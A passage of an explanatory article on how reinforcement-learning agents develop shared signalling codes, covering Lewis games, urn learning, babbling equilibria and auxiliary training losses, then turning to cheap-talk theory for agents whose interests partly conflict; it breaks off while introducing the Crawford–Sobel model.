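# How learning agents come to share a language, and why conflicting interests can make their first signals unreliable

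## What common ground is and why learning agents lack it

Emergent communication is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how agents without a common language come to share one. An agent, in this field, is a program or a person that observes, acts and receives rewards. In the simplest set-up, one agent, the sender, sees some fact about its surroundings, called the state, and sends a symbol over a single channel to another agent, the receiver. The receiver sees the symbol but not the state, and has to act. At the start the symbols mean nothing because no past use connects them with any state, so a receiver that sees symbol 7 learns nothing from it.

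The agents do receive a reward, a number that measures how well things went after each one acted. Each also has a policy, a rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. Each learns by changing its policy so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of such work with neural networks, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain that the type of channel makes a large difference. If a message is a string of continuous numbers, training can send error corrections back through the channel from one network to the other, so the two agents amount to one big network. Corrections can't pass back this way when the message is a discrete symbol. Each agent then learns only from reward and treats the other as part of its environment, with no access to its internal states. Such agents are called independent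 learners.

### Common ground between people

When two strangers talk, each almost always takes a great deal for granted already and assumes the other does too. Philosophers and psychologists call this shared background common ground. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, begins with the simplest version, in which common ground is just common belief, meaning that everyone in the conversation believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

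The extra levels of knowledge about what others know affect what people can take for granted in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and separately emails Barney the same message. Both men now have the information, but neither knows that the other has it, so neither can mention "her visit" to the other and be sure of being understood. If Betty writes to both of them in one email, her visit becomes common ground between them.

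Language is itself part of this background. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. If Bob didn't know she had a sister, he does now. For this to work, Stalnaker has to assume it is already common belief between them that both are competent speakers of English and expect each other to speak appropriately.

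In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions, and they focus mainly on how people maintain it. They use "grounding" to mean establishing, during a conversation, that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for the purpose at hand. In a recorded conversation they quote, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had uttered a question the first time but had not yet succeeded in asking it.

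Barbara repaired the misunderstanding with more English, but independent learners have no shared language to fall back on. A receiver cannot ask what symbol 7 means, because the question would be another symbol without a meaning. Stalnaker's definition also requires beliefs about other people's beliefs, which a simple learning program need not have. Two such programs can still have policies that fit together, so that the receiver responds to each message in the way that suits the sender's use of it. This fit involves less than common ground between people but serves the same purpose.

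Formal theories of communication have often skipped over how agents establish common ground. In *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023) argue that earlier models of cooperative communication all assumed perfect and complete sharing of knowledge, and so left out the core challenge.

### The Lewis signalling game

The standard model of a language that starts from nothing is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. Paul Revere's lanterns make a good illustration. *How the Signal Lanterns Started to Glow in American Culture* (2018), a post on the history blog Boston 1775, reprints Revere's account of the code. He says he agreed with a Colonel Conant and some other gentlemen that two lanterns in the North Church steeple would mean the British were going out by water, and one would mean they were going by land. The code was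 arbitrary, and the men fixed it by talking. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a version without this agreement, in which the sexton of the church can see which kind of invasion is coming but has no meaningful signal to send.

Call the two states s1 and s2, and let each occur half the time. The sender has two messages, m1 and m2. The receiver has two acts, a1 and a2. Both players get 1 if the act matches the state (a1 in s1, a2 in s2) and 0 otherwise, so their interests coincide completely. A sender's policy assigns a message to each state and a receiver's policy assigns an act to each message. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks*, write out the four possible policies on each side. The average reward for each of the sixteen pairings follows directly:

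| Sender's policy | m1→a1, m2→a2 | m1→a2, m2→a1 | always a1 | always a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1→m1, s2→m2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| s1→m2, s2→m1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always m1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always m2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The game has two perfect codes, which are the two pairings that earn the full reward. Nothing in the game favours either. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals*, a book on how signals come to carry information, that the players' payoffs stay the same if both switch the messages around in the same way.

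Because of that symmetry, neither player can settle on a code alone. Suppose the sender decides that m1 will stand for s1 and m2 for s2. The receiver does not know this. If it is equally likely to adopt either reading, the pair's expected reward is ½, the same as if the receiver had ignored the messages. A receiver that fixes its reading first is no better off. Once the players share a perfect code, however, a player who departs from it alone always does worse, which is why Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, calls such codes strict equilibria. In the table, the reward drops from 1 to ½ or 0.

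A pair can also get stuck at a reward of ½. Suppose the sender always sends m1 and the receiver always does a1. If only the sender begins to distinguish the states, the reward stays at ½ because the receiver ignores the messages. If only the receiver begins to respond to messages, the reward stays at ½ because the message never varies. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, receivers ignore them, and neither side gains by changing alone. To do better, both players have to change to the same code, and if they change to opposite codes they get nothing.

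Lewis explained how players arrive at a shared code by assuming that they choose rationally and have common knowledge of their situation, so they start with a good deal of common ground. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes how Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple forms of learning.

### Understanding a message and believing it

In the Lewis game, the receiver only has to learn what the messages mean. Once it knows, it has good reason to act on them, because the sender loses whenever the receiver makes a mistake. With other payoffs, a receiver can know what a message means and still have no reason to believe it.

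The messages here are cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco, an employer that does not know and thinks the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally's ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and 1 to Rayco. If her ability is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to her and 3 to Rayco. A job that does not match her ability is worth nothing to either. So Sally tells Rayco which ability she has. Rayco understands the words and has good reason to believe them, since a lie would hurt Sally too.

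If one payoff changes so that a low-ability Sally would get 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better, Sally will claim high ability whether or not she has it. Rayco still understands her but no longer has reason to believe her, so its best course is to give every applicant the undemanding job. That earns Rayco 1.5 on average, compared with the 2 it would earn if it could learn the truth. A high-ability Sally gets 0, even though her claim was honest.

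Go back to the original payoffs, and let Sally say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low. Farrell and Rabin observe that this works as well as English, provided that Rayco understands the code. If Rayco does not, it faces an honest applicant whom it has every reason to believe, and it still cannot tell which job to give her. (Their real-life comparison is the American visitor to Greece, where "ne" means yes.)

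The remaining case combines the swordfish code with the changed payoffs. Rayco does not know what "swordfish" means, and if it found out, it would have no reason to believe the message. Independent learners whose interests partly conflict can begin in this position.

Unless Rayco both understands Sally and believes her, it always gives her the undemanding job and earns 1.5. Somebody who watched only Rayco's decisions could not tell whether it failed to understand her or did not believe her. The same goes for a pair of trained agents in which the receiver ignores the sender. The two problems need different remedies, because practice with the code would help a Rayco that does not understand an honest Sally, but not one that understands her and rightly doubts her.

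The distinction also affects how seriously to take the babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course, and in some games it is the only equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin nevertheless call it absurd when Sally has no motive to lie. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to think that. This seems right about people, but agents whose messages have no usual meaning lack that starting point.

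### Conflict before a language exists

If Sally wants the demanding job even when her ability is low, her interests coincide with Rayco's when she is able and conflict when she is not. Game theorists call this mixed motives. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on how artificial agents and people might cooperate better, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) place mixed motives in the wide range of cases between pure common interest and pure conflict, and they think pure conflict is rare in the real world.

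Dafoe and colleagues state that without common ground all signals are meaningless, even between two agents with the same interests and no limit on the data they can send. They count a shared picture of the physical world as common ground along with a shared vocabulary, so two agents may have some common ground and still be unable to talk. Building the rest takes a lot of effort. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the initial effort of developing shared representations from the effort of using them each time. Humans make much of the initial effort in their early years, when they learn to use words in ways their family and community understand, and they communicate more easily for the rest of their lives. How much initial effort is worthwhile depends on the use. Scuba divers get by with a small set of signs, each with one precise meaning, whereas American Sign Language is as ambiguous and open-ended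 as a spoken language and serves a far richer set of circumstances. For machines, the corresponding problem is bootstrapping, which means building shared meaning when neither side starts with any.

Two small games in the agenda show how conflicting interests complicate communication. In the Stag Hunt, two players get 1 each if both hunt stag and 0 each if both hunt hare, but a player who hunts stag alone gets −1.2. One word is enough to coordinate them, because if one player says "stag" and the other understands, the listener does best to hunt stag too, which gives the speaker every reason to follow through. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one announces that she will drive straight, the other may pretend not to hear, believe or understand her, so even apparent confusion can be a tactic. The players may end up ignoring each other, and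 may collide despite having had ample opportunity to talk. Dafoe and colleagues regard the incentive to deceive, and the risk it creates for listeners, as the fundamental problem of communication when interests partly conflict.

Lazaridou and Baroni treat the lack of common ground and the incentive to deceive under separate headings. Together, these problems suggest that conflicting interests do the most harm early, before the agents have a language. The argument for this needs two more terms, which Lazaridou and Baroni take from earlier work on measuring communication. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages vary with what it has observed. Positive listening means that a receiver's actions vary with the messages it gets.

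1. Agents that begin without shared meanings can learn what a message means only from its use, that is, from which states it accompanies and which rewards follow when the receiver acts on it.
2. When interests partly conflict, a sender sometimes earns more if the receiver acts on a mistake. Its own reward therefore teaches it to send misleading messages.
3. A receiver that acts on misleading messages loses reward by doing so. It learns to act in the same way whatever the message, and positive listening disappears.
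4. A sender that the receiver ignores earns the same whatever it sends. It has no reason to inform, positive signalling disappears too, and the pair settles into a babbling equilibrium that neither can leave alone.
5. Children escape this because their first partners are cooperative. Their caregivers mostly want them to understand, so children know what many words mean before they have to ask whether a speaker is honest.

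Some of these claims are better supported than others. The agents' setup implies that meaning has to come from use, and the table for the Lewis game shows why no agent leaves a babbling equilibrium on its own. The claim that a receiver would respond to some misleading messages by ignoring all messages is much less certain, because the receiver might discount them and use whatever information is left. The claim about children is empirical, and word learning may not depend on caregivers' cooperation even if caregivers are cooperative.

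Deception without a language is also an odd idea. Farrell and Rabin include among their equilibria one in which Sally says "my ability is low" exactly when it is high, and Rayco, knowing this, gives her the demanding job. She deceives nobody, because they both take the words to mean that her ability is high. Similarly, a sender in its first rounds of training has no shared meanings to lie with. It can mislead a receiver only after the receiver has begun to act on its messages. The argument therefore depends on a period when the code is established enough for the sender to gain by misleading the receiver, but still too fragile to survive being used that way.

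## How signals acquire meaning when interests coincide

When agents are learning a code, their early messages are unreliable even if neither agent has anything to gain by misleading the other. In the Lewis game, this is only because the sender has not yet settled which message to send in each state.

### Six rounds with urns

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, study players that choose by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked m1 and one marked m2. The receiver has one urn for each message, and each starts with one ball marked a1 and one marked a2. In every round a fair coin picks the state. The sender draws a ball from that state's urn and sends the message marked on it. The receiver draws a ball from that message's urn and performs the act marked on it. Both then put their balls back. If the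 act matches the state, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. Otherwise they add nothing.

This is about as simple as learning from reward can get. Neither player needs to know that the other exists. The table follows one possible run. It lists only the sender's balls because the receiver's always match them. Each time the sender gains an m1 ball in its s1 urn, the receiver gains an a1 ball in its m1 urn.

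| Round | State | Message | Act | Result | s1 urn (m1 : m2) | s2 urn (m1 : m2) | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | s1 | m1 | a1 | win | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 0.514 |
| 2 | s2 | m1 | a1 | loss | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 0.514 |
| 3 | s2 | m2 | a2 | win | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 0.556 |
| 4 | s1 | m2 | a1 | win | 2 : 2 | 1 : 2 | 0.514 |
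| 5 | s1 | m1 | a1 | win | 3 : 2 | 1 : 2 | 0.533 |
| 6 | s2 | m2 | a2 | win | 3 : 2 | 1 : 3 | 0.561 |

In round 1 the receiver won by doing a1 after m1, which made it more likely to do the same in round 2. It did, and lost, because this time the sender had sent m1 in the other state. Round 4 set the players back more, even though they won it. By chance, the sender sent m2 in s1 and the receiver did a1, as the opposite code requires, so the balls added after this win cancelled the progress from round 3.

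Chance differences tend to grow, though, because a round succeeds only when both draws fit the same code. After round 3, every urn holds two balls that fit one code (m1 for s1, m2 for s2) and one ball that fits the opposite code. The next round succeeds through the favoured code with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and through the opposite code with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A code with two thirds of the balls therefore gets, on average, four fifths of the new ones. With nine tenths of the balls, it would get nearly 99% of the new ones.

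Argiento and colleagues have an exact formula for the chance of success. Let the s1 urn hold a balls for m1 and b for m2, and let the s2 urn hold c for m1 and d for m2. The chance that the next round succeeds is

½ + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

So it never falls below one half. It equals one half only when ad = bc, that is, when the sender mixes its two messages in the same proportions whatever the state, so they carry no information. Argiento and colleagues show that this balance is unstable. On average, learning moves the pair further towards whichever code it is already closer to, and the random draws are enough to move it off the balance point. They prove that, with probability 1, the share of rounds won approaches 100%, and that each of the two perfect codes emerges with probability one half.

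The theorem concerns the long run, but the pair in the table has played only six rounds. At this stage, the sender sends m1 in 60% of s1 rounds and m2 in 75% of s2 rounds. A receiver that always did a1 after m1 and a2 after m2 would succeed 67.5% of the time, but the actual receiver succeeds only 56% of the time. Of the 44 percentage points separating the pair from a perfect score, about 32 come from the sender's ambiguity and about 11 from the receiver's failure to always choose the best act for each signal.

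Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, derive a similar split for the error of neural networks that play Lewis games. One part measures how ambiguous the messages are, and the other measures how far the receiver is from the best possible reading of them. If the receiver always read the messages as well as possible, the sender would only have to make them unambiguous. But a receiver that is still learning falls short of that, so the sender also has to adapt to the receiver's current reading, which may be poor.

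### Codes that stay partly ambiguous

The two-state game with equally likely states is unusually favourable. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) extends the analysis to any number of equally likely states and any number of messages. The same urn learning still raises the expected reward on average, but it can end in a code that fails to distinguish some states.

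Hu and colleagues' result can be shown as a diagram in which a line joins a state and a message if the sender keeps using that message for that state forever. The lines sort the states and messages into connected groups. They prove that learning can end, with positive probability, in any pattern where every state and message has at least one line and every group has exactly one state or exactly one message. In a group with one state and several messages, the messages are synonyms. A group with one message and several states is a bottleneck, because the receiver can't tell those states apart.

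With two states and two messages, only the perfect codes fit this description. If the sender used m1 for both states, m2 would have no state left to stand for. With three states and three messages, an imperfect code can fit too. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) gives an example in which the sender uses m1 for both s1 and s2, and picks at random between m2 and m3 in s3. The receiver does a3 after m2 or m3, and guesses between a1 and a2 after m1. The pair always succeeds in s3 and succeeds half the time in the other two states, so its average is 2/3.

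A sender trying to improve this code makes things worse at first. If it starts using m2 for s2 and keeps m3 for s3, the receiver still takes m2 to mean s3, so the pair fails every time in s2 and its average drops to 1/2. The sender also has no unused message with which to experiment safely.

Barrett and Zollman report 1,000 runs of a million rounds each for games of three sizes. Urn learners failed to reach a good code in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. The pairs that failed still did much better than babbling, so a receiver benefits from using even a partly ambiguous code. These pairs succeeded in about two thirds of rounds in the three-state game and about three quarters in the four-state game, and most of those in the eight-state game succeeded in more than 75% of rounds.

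The rate of failure also depends on the learning rule. The urn players never remove a ball, so an early success with a poor code permanently affects their choices. Barrett and Zollman tried a rule that adds two balls after a success and removes one after a failure. In the eight-state game, the share of runs that ended close to a perfect code rose from about 41% to 89%. They conclude that forgetting helps because it stops players from keeping a poor habit that partly worked in the past.

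### When a receiver should listen

Differences in how likely the states are can do more harm than additional states. Barrett (2006) found that such differences make flawed codes more likely. In simulations by Argiento and colleagues, some pairs ended up not communicating at all, even with only two states and two messages, because the receiver ignored the messages and always chose the act that suited the more common state. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof that large populations in which successful strategies spread reach the same outcome from a range of starting points.

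The urns show how this can happen. Suppose s1 occurs in 70% of rounds. At the start the messages mean nothing, so a1 is right 70% of the time whichever message the receiver gets, and both of its urns tend to fill with a1 balls. Once each urn holds three a1 balls to one a2 ball, and if the messages still carry no information, the next ball added is seven times as likely to be a1 as a2 (0.7 × 3/4 against 0.3 × 1/4). The receiver's preference for a1 reinforces itself just as a code does, and it starts to grow before the messages mean anything.

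A receiver that calculated its best response would have good reason to behave this way. Suppose the sender's message is right with probability q in either state, and the receiver knows which message goes with which state. The receiver succeeds with probability q if it follows the messages and 0.7 if it ignores them and always does a1, so following them is better only when q is greater than 0.7.

The same threshold follows from what the receiver should believe when it hears that the rarer state, s2, has occurred. The message for s2 arrives correctly in a share 0.3q of all rounds and wrongly in a share 0.7(1 − q). The receiver should switch to a2 only if the correct share is larger, which requires q > 0.7. If q = 0.6, the message raises the probability of s2 from 30% to 39%, but s1 is still more likely, so the receiver should ignore the message even though it carries information about the state.

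With equally likely states, by contrast, ignoring the messages earns only 0.5, so any q above 0.5 is worth acting on. A q below 0.5 is just as useful once the receiver learns to reverse the messages, whereas in the unequal game reversing them helps only when q is below 0.3. Even a slight regularity in the sender's behaviour therefore gives the receiver something to gain, which is a large part of why the game that Argiento and colleagues analyse always ends in successful communication. In the unequal game, a sender has to get from 0.5 to 0.7 before a reward-maximising receiver responds at all, and until then the sender's own reward gives it no reason to improve. Deliberate lies would lower q further, but an honest sender's inexperience is enough to keep it below 0.7.

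### Why agents can go on babbling

This threshold makes sense of a remark in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019). The paper notes that babbling can be stable among neural networks in some tasks, although one might expect otherwise, since if either agent used the channel even weakly, the other would have something to learn from. If there is a single best way to act without communication, a receiver should ignore any sender whose messages are close enough to random. The 70:30 game has such a policy, "always do a1", but when the states are equally likely, "always a1" and "always a2" tie.

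Eccles and colleagues add that a common training technique makes the problem worse. Many methods include an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for choosing unpredictably, which keeps an agent from fixing on the first thing that happens to work. When a sender chooses unpredictably, its messages carry less information about the state. If the receiver ignores the messages, the sender's choices affect only the bonus, so q settles at exactly 0.5.

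A receiver that follows only some messages may not give the sender enough reason to make them reliable. Suppose that in the 70:30 game the receiver follows the message in a fraction f of rounds and does a1 in the rest. In either state, the right message then earns the sender f more than the wrong one. If the sender's bonus is w times the entropy of its choice, measured with natural logarithms, it does best by sending the right message with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−f/w)). Following messages is better for the receiver than always doing a1 only if q is above 0.7, which requires f to be more than about 0.85w. With w = 0.1, the receiver would have to follow more than about 8.5% of messages, at a loss to itself, before the sender had reason to make them worth following.

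Equal states remove the threshold, but the incentive to begin is still very weak. In 2006, Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, set this out for a two-state game in which a correct guess earns both agents 1 and a wrong one costs them 1. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that the sender sends m1 in s1 and in s2. Let r1 and r2 be the probabilities that the receiver does a1 after m1 and after m2. When the two communicate, their expected reward is

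(p1 − p2)(r1 − r2).

The first bracket is the sender's positive signalling and the second is the receiver's positive listening. If either bracket is zero, as in the babbling equilibrium, changing the other alone brings no gain. Eccles and colleagues call this kind of difficulty a joint exploration problem, since neither agent benefits much until both have changed.

Now suppose that talking and listening each reduce an agent's reward. In the experiments of Lőrincz and colleagues, all four probabilities start between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither bracket can be larger than 0.2 and their product cannot be larger than 0.04. A perfect code would bring 1. The receiver at first listens three quarters of the time, so a message brings its sender at most 0.03 on average. If talking takes away more than that, the sender loses by talking from the start, even if the amount is a small fraction of what a perfect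 code would bring. The sender learns to speak less and the receiver learns to listen less. Meanwhile, the probabilities that could form a code drift more or less at random, because there is so little reward to guide them. Lőrincz and colleagues conclude that the agents learn that communication is useless before they have had time to develop a working code.

Each version of the experiment was run 1,000 times, with up to 1,000 rounds per run. When the agents did not model each other, the share of runs that ended in a working code fell as the penalty for signalling rose. Agents that could observe each other's rewards and worked out their best response agreed even when the penalty was high. The exception was when each agent planned its code on the assumption that the other would adapt to it. These agents agreed only about half the time, which is the rate one would expect if each picked one of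 the two perfect codes and waited for the other to follow.

The paper's title is too strong. According to its discussion section, a partner whose policy stays fixed can act as a teacher, and the other agent can then learn its code without modeling its intentions. The argument about costs also doesn't apply directly to cheap talk, which is free. But the product of two small bracketed terms is small whether or not talk is free, and a real learner has to detect it amid a lot of noise.

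### Rewarding signalling and listening directly

Eccles and colleagues tried to break the deadlock by adding terms to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. These terms were meant to train each agent to do its half of the job before the other agent had learned its half.

For the sender, the aim is a high mutual information between its messages and what it has observed:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

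H(m) is the entropy of its messages over all situations, and H(m | x) is the entropy of its message in one particular situation x. The difference is greatest when the sender uses all its messages equally often overall but always sends the same one in the same situation. Training for this directly gave poor results. Eccles and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies with nearly deterministic senders: the corrections grow without limit there, and a sender cannot move gradually from one such policy to another. They therefore asked for some unpredictability to remain, and used the loss

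−λH(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²,

where λ sets the weight of the first term and H_target is typically about half of the highest possible entropy.

For the receiver, they compared its behaviour with and without the messages. They trained a second set of outputs to predict what the receiver would do on average if it had seen everything except the messages. The loss is the negative of the total difference between the two sets of action probabilities:

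−Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|.

Here x includes the messages, x′ leaves them out, and the sum runs over the receiver's possible actions a. The loss is lower when the messages change the receiver's behaviour more.

Neither term contains information about which code would be useful. A sender could satisfy its term by reporting something irrelevant to the task, and most ways of reacting to messages make a receiver perform worse, especially before the sender has a good code. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted the agents to start using the channel so that the ordinary reward could then improve how they used it.

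In their first test, Eccles and colleagues had two agents work together to add handwritten digits. The sender sees an image of one digit and chooses one of 20 messages. The receiver sees the message and a second digit, and must name the total, which has 19 possible values. Both get a reward of 1 if the answer is correct. A receiver that knows only its own digit has ten possible totals to choose from and is right a tenth of the time. The researchers trained the agents independently, 50 times under each condition, and counted a run as good if the final reward was above 0.2.

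| Added loss | Digit sum: good runs | Treasure Hunt: good runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Without the added losses, every digit-sum run failed, and the reward stayed at 0.1. Weak incentives of the kind in the product formula seem to explain this failure better than a common state that the receiver always bets on, which can't be the cause because the ten digits are about equally likely. Eccles and colleagues measured these incentives at intervals during training by calculating how much the receiver could gain by making the best use of the current sender's messages, and how much the sender could gain by sending the best messages to the current receiver. Without the added losses, both gains stayed low throughout.

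When the receiver had the listening loss, the sender's possible gain rose first and the receiver's followed. With the signalling loss, the receiver's gain rose first. So a change in one agent seems to give the other a reason to learn, and ordinary reward can then drive most of the remaining learning. But it matters what the agent learns to do. When Eccles and colleagues rewarded the sender for influencing the receiver, they had no good runs. A sender can maximise its influence on a given receiver with messages unrelated to the digit it sees.

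The second environment, Treasure Hunt, is closer to the conditions in which communication would be useful. Two agents move around a grid where four vertical tunnels lead down from a passage at the top, and one tunnel has treasure at the bottom. One agent, in the top passage, can go down and collect the treasure but has to search for it. The other, in a passage just below the tunnels, can find the treasure more easily but can't reach it. Each agent sees only a five-by-five square around itself and can send one of five symbols at every step. Each time the treasure is collected, both agents get a reward of 1 and the treasure reappears in a random tunnel. The game lasts 500 steps. Here a good run was one that scored more than 13, the best final reward in 50 runs without a communication channel.

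Without help, 28% of the Treasure Hunt runs were good, so independent learners do sometimes solve the joint exploration problem. With both losses, 94% were good, and the average reward over all runs rose from 12.5 to 15.1.

Many of the codes were still crude. In a typical run with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the other three. When the finder sent one of its symbols, the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time. These agents had moved beyond babbling but got stuck at a partly ambiguous code, much as urn learners do in larger Lewis games.

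A correlation of this sort does not prove that the receiver uses the messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents on simple games and found messages that predicted the sender's own next action but had no effect on the other agent. The agents showed positive signalling without positive listening, as a by-product of the task and the network design. Eccles and colleagues checked for listening by changing the messages. In the same typical run, they replaced the finder's messages with the symbol for the rightmost tunnel, and the collector reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone.

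All of this work used games of pure common interest. Eccles and colleagues leave open whether their training losses would help in other games, since an agent disposed to signal and listen is also easier to exploit.

### Learning a protocol from scratch in 2025

Eccles and colleagues wrote in 2019 that straightforward independent learning performed poorly at communication. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) had much better results with it in *From Grunts to Grammar*. They trained agents on foraging games, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and no shared parameters. The agents learned how to move and which signals to send from the reward alone, and succeeded in more than 95% of episodes.

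In one game, two agents move on a five-by-five grid that contains two items with different scores. Each agent learns the score of only one item. At each step, each agent can send one of four symbols. To win, both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment, within ten steps. Each agent receives a reward of 1 plus a speed bonus for a win, and −1 for a failure. In the other game, they must collect two items in the order they appeared, though it is possible that neither agent saw both appear.

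The messages contributed a lot to this success. An agent that sees a very high or very low score can guess alone which item is better, so Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also tested episodes in which both scores were high. Agents won 85% of these when they could exchange messages but not see each other, 40% when they could do neither, and 60% when they could see each other but not exchange messages, presumably by watching where their partner went. A simple statistical classifier could also use the messages alone to predict, better than chance, where an item was and when it had appeared.

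The cause of the improvement is less clear. The tasks differ from those of 2019, and nobody has run both sets of agents on the same game. The foraging games also penalize failure, which helped urn learners in Barrett and Zollman's simulations, and they let agents exchange several messages before committing. The study therefore shows that independent learners can build a code from nothing in a small cooperative world, without special loss terms for signalling or listening, but not that the joint exploration problem is solved in general.

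Two agents that had trained only with each other won 98.7% of their games together, but when Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues paired an agent with a copy of itself, the copies won only 6.5%. Each agent had learned to interpret its partner's messages but not its own. This can happen because a two-way channel amounts to two Lewis games, one in each direction, each with its own arbitrary code. As long as the same two agents always play together, their rewards don't require the two codes to match.

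Both remedies worked by giving an agent more than one partner to adapt to. Agents that sometimes played with copies of themselves during training won 96.8% of their games with those copies, the same rate as with a different agent. When a third agent joined the group, agents won 94.4% of games with their own copies, even though none had practised with itself. In a ring of 15 agents that trained only with themselves and their immediate neighbours, success fell gradually as the distance between two agents grew, so agents that had never met could understand each other to some extent if they were close enough.

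Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues doubt that the method will carry over easily to visual games or robot control. They suggest that harder tasks may require agents to share parameters or training corrections, and so no longer learn independently.

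## How much can be said honestly when interests partly conflict

The agents that learned codes in the previous section shared a reward, so neither gained from the other's mistakes. Economists who study cheap talk mostly assume that the players already know what each message means, and ask which messages a listener should believe when the players want different things. Their results show how much such players could communicate once they shared a language.

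### Announcing a plan

Farrell and Rabin call a statement of intent self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. They call it self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A message that is both seems highly credible to them.

In their version of the Stag Hunt, Artemis and Calliope each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. As in the version in the first section, Artemis's message "stag" is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it, Artemis earns 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it.

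However, the message fails the other test. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, perhaps because she doubts Calliope, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope does not, so she would still say "stag". The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that Calliope therefore learns nothing from the message. Calliope also has good reason to be careful, since hunting stag is better for her only if the chance that Artemis will join in is above 7/8. Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's argument seriously but suspect that talk would help the two hunters anyway.

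A small change to the payoffs removes the objection. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) used a Stag Hunt in which a player who chooses rabbits gets 55 whatever the other player does, and so gains nothing by falsely saying "stag".

In one version of Chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 70 each, and two who both go straight get 40 each. If only one swerves, she gets 50 and the other gets 80. The announcement "I will go straight" is self-committing, because if the other driver believes it and swerves, the speaker earns more by going straight. But the speaker wants the other driver to swerve whatever she plans to do herself, since that raises her payoff from 40 to 80 if she goes straight and from 50 to 70 if she swerves. A determined driver and a bluffing one would therefore make the same announcement, so the listener has reason to ignore it.

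Duffy and Feltovich had students play ten rounds of each game, with a new opponent every round. In some sessions, from the second round on, one player in each pair could first send a message about what they planned to do. In the Stag Hunt, talk raised the share of pairs that coordinated from 51% to 84%. In Chicken, where coordination means exactly one driver swerves, the share rose only from 47.5% to 53%.

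That is roughly what the two tests predict, but a third game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, fit less well. Each player in it earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so a promise to cooperate fails both tests. Yet talk raised cooperation from 22% to 40%. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. An agent that starts from nothing and learns only from its own reward has no such habit of honesty.

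### Reporting a fact with a bias

Sally, the job applicant from the first section, had private information about her ability. Suppose her ability can lie anywhere on a scale, and she would like Rayco to think it slightly higher than it is. If her claims have to be precise, honest talk seems impossible, because whatever Rayco subtracts from every claim, Sally can add to hers. Farrell and Rabin point out that messages don't have to be precise. If Sally can choose only between a few coarse claims, the next one up may exaggerate her ability more than she wants.

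Crawford and Sobel (1982) formalized this idea in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the most common version of their model, the state θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. The receiver loses (a − θ)², so it wants an action equal to the state. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants an action that is higher than the state by the bias b. Both know b.

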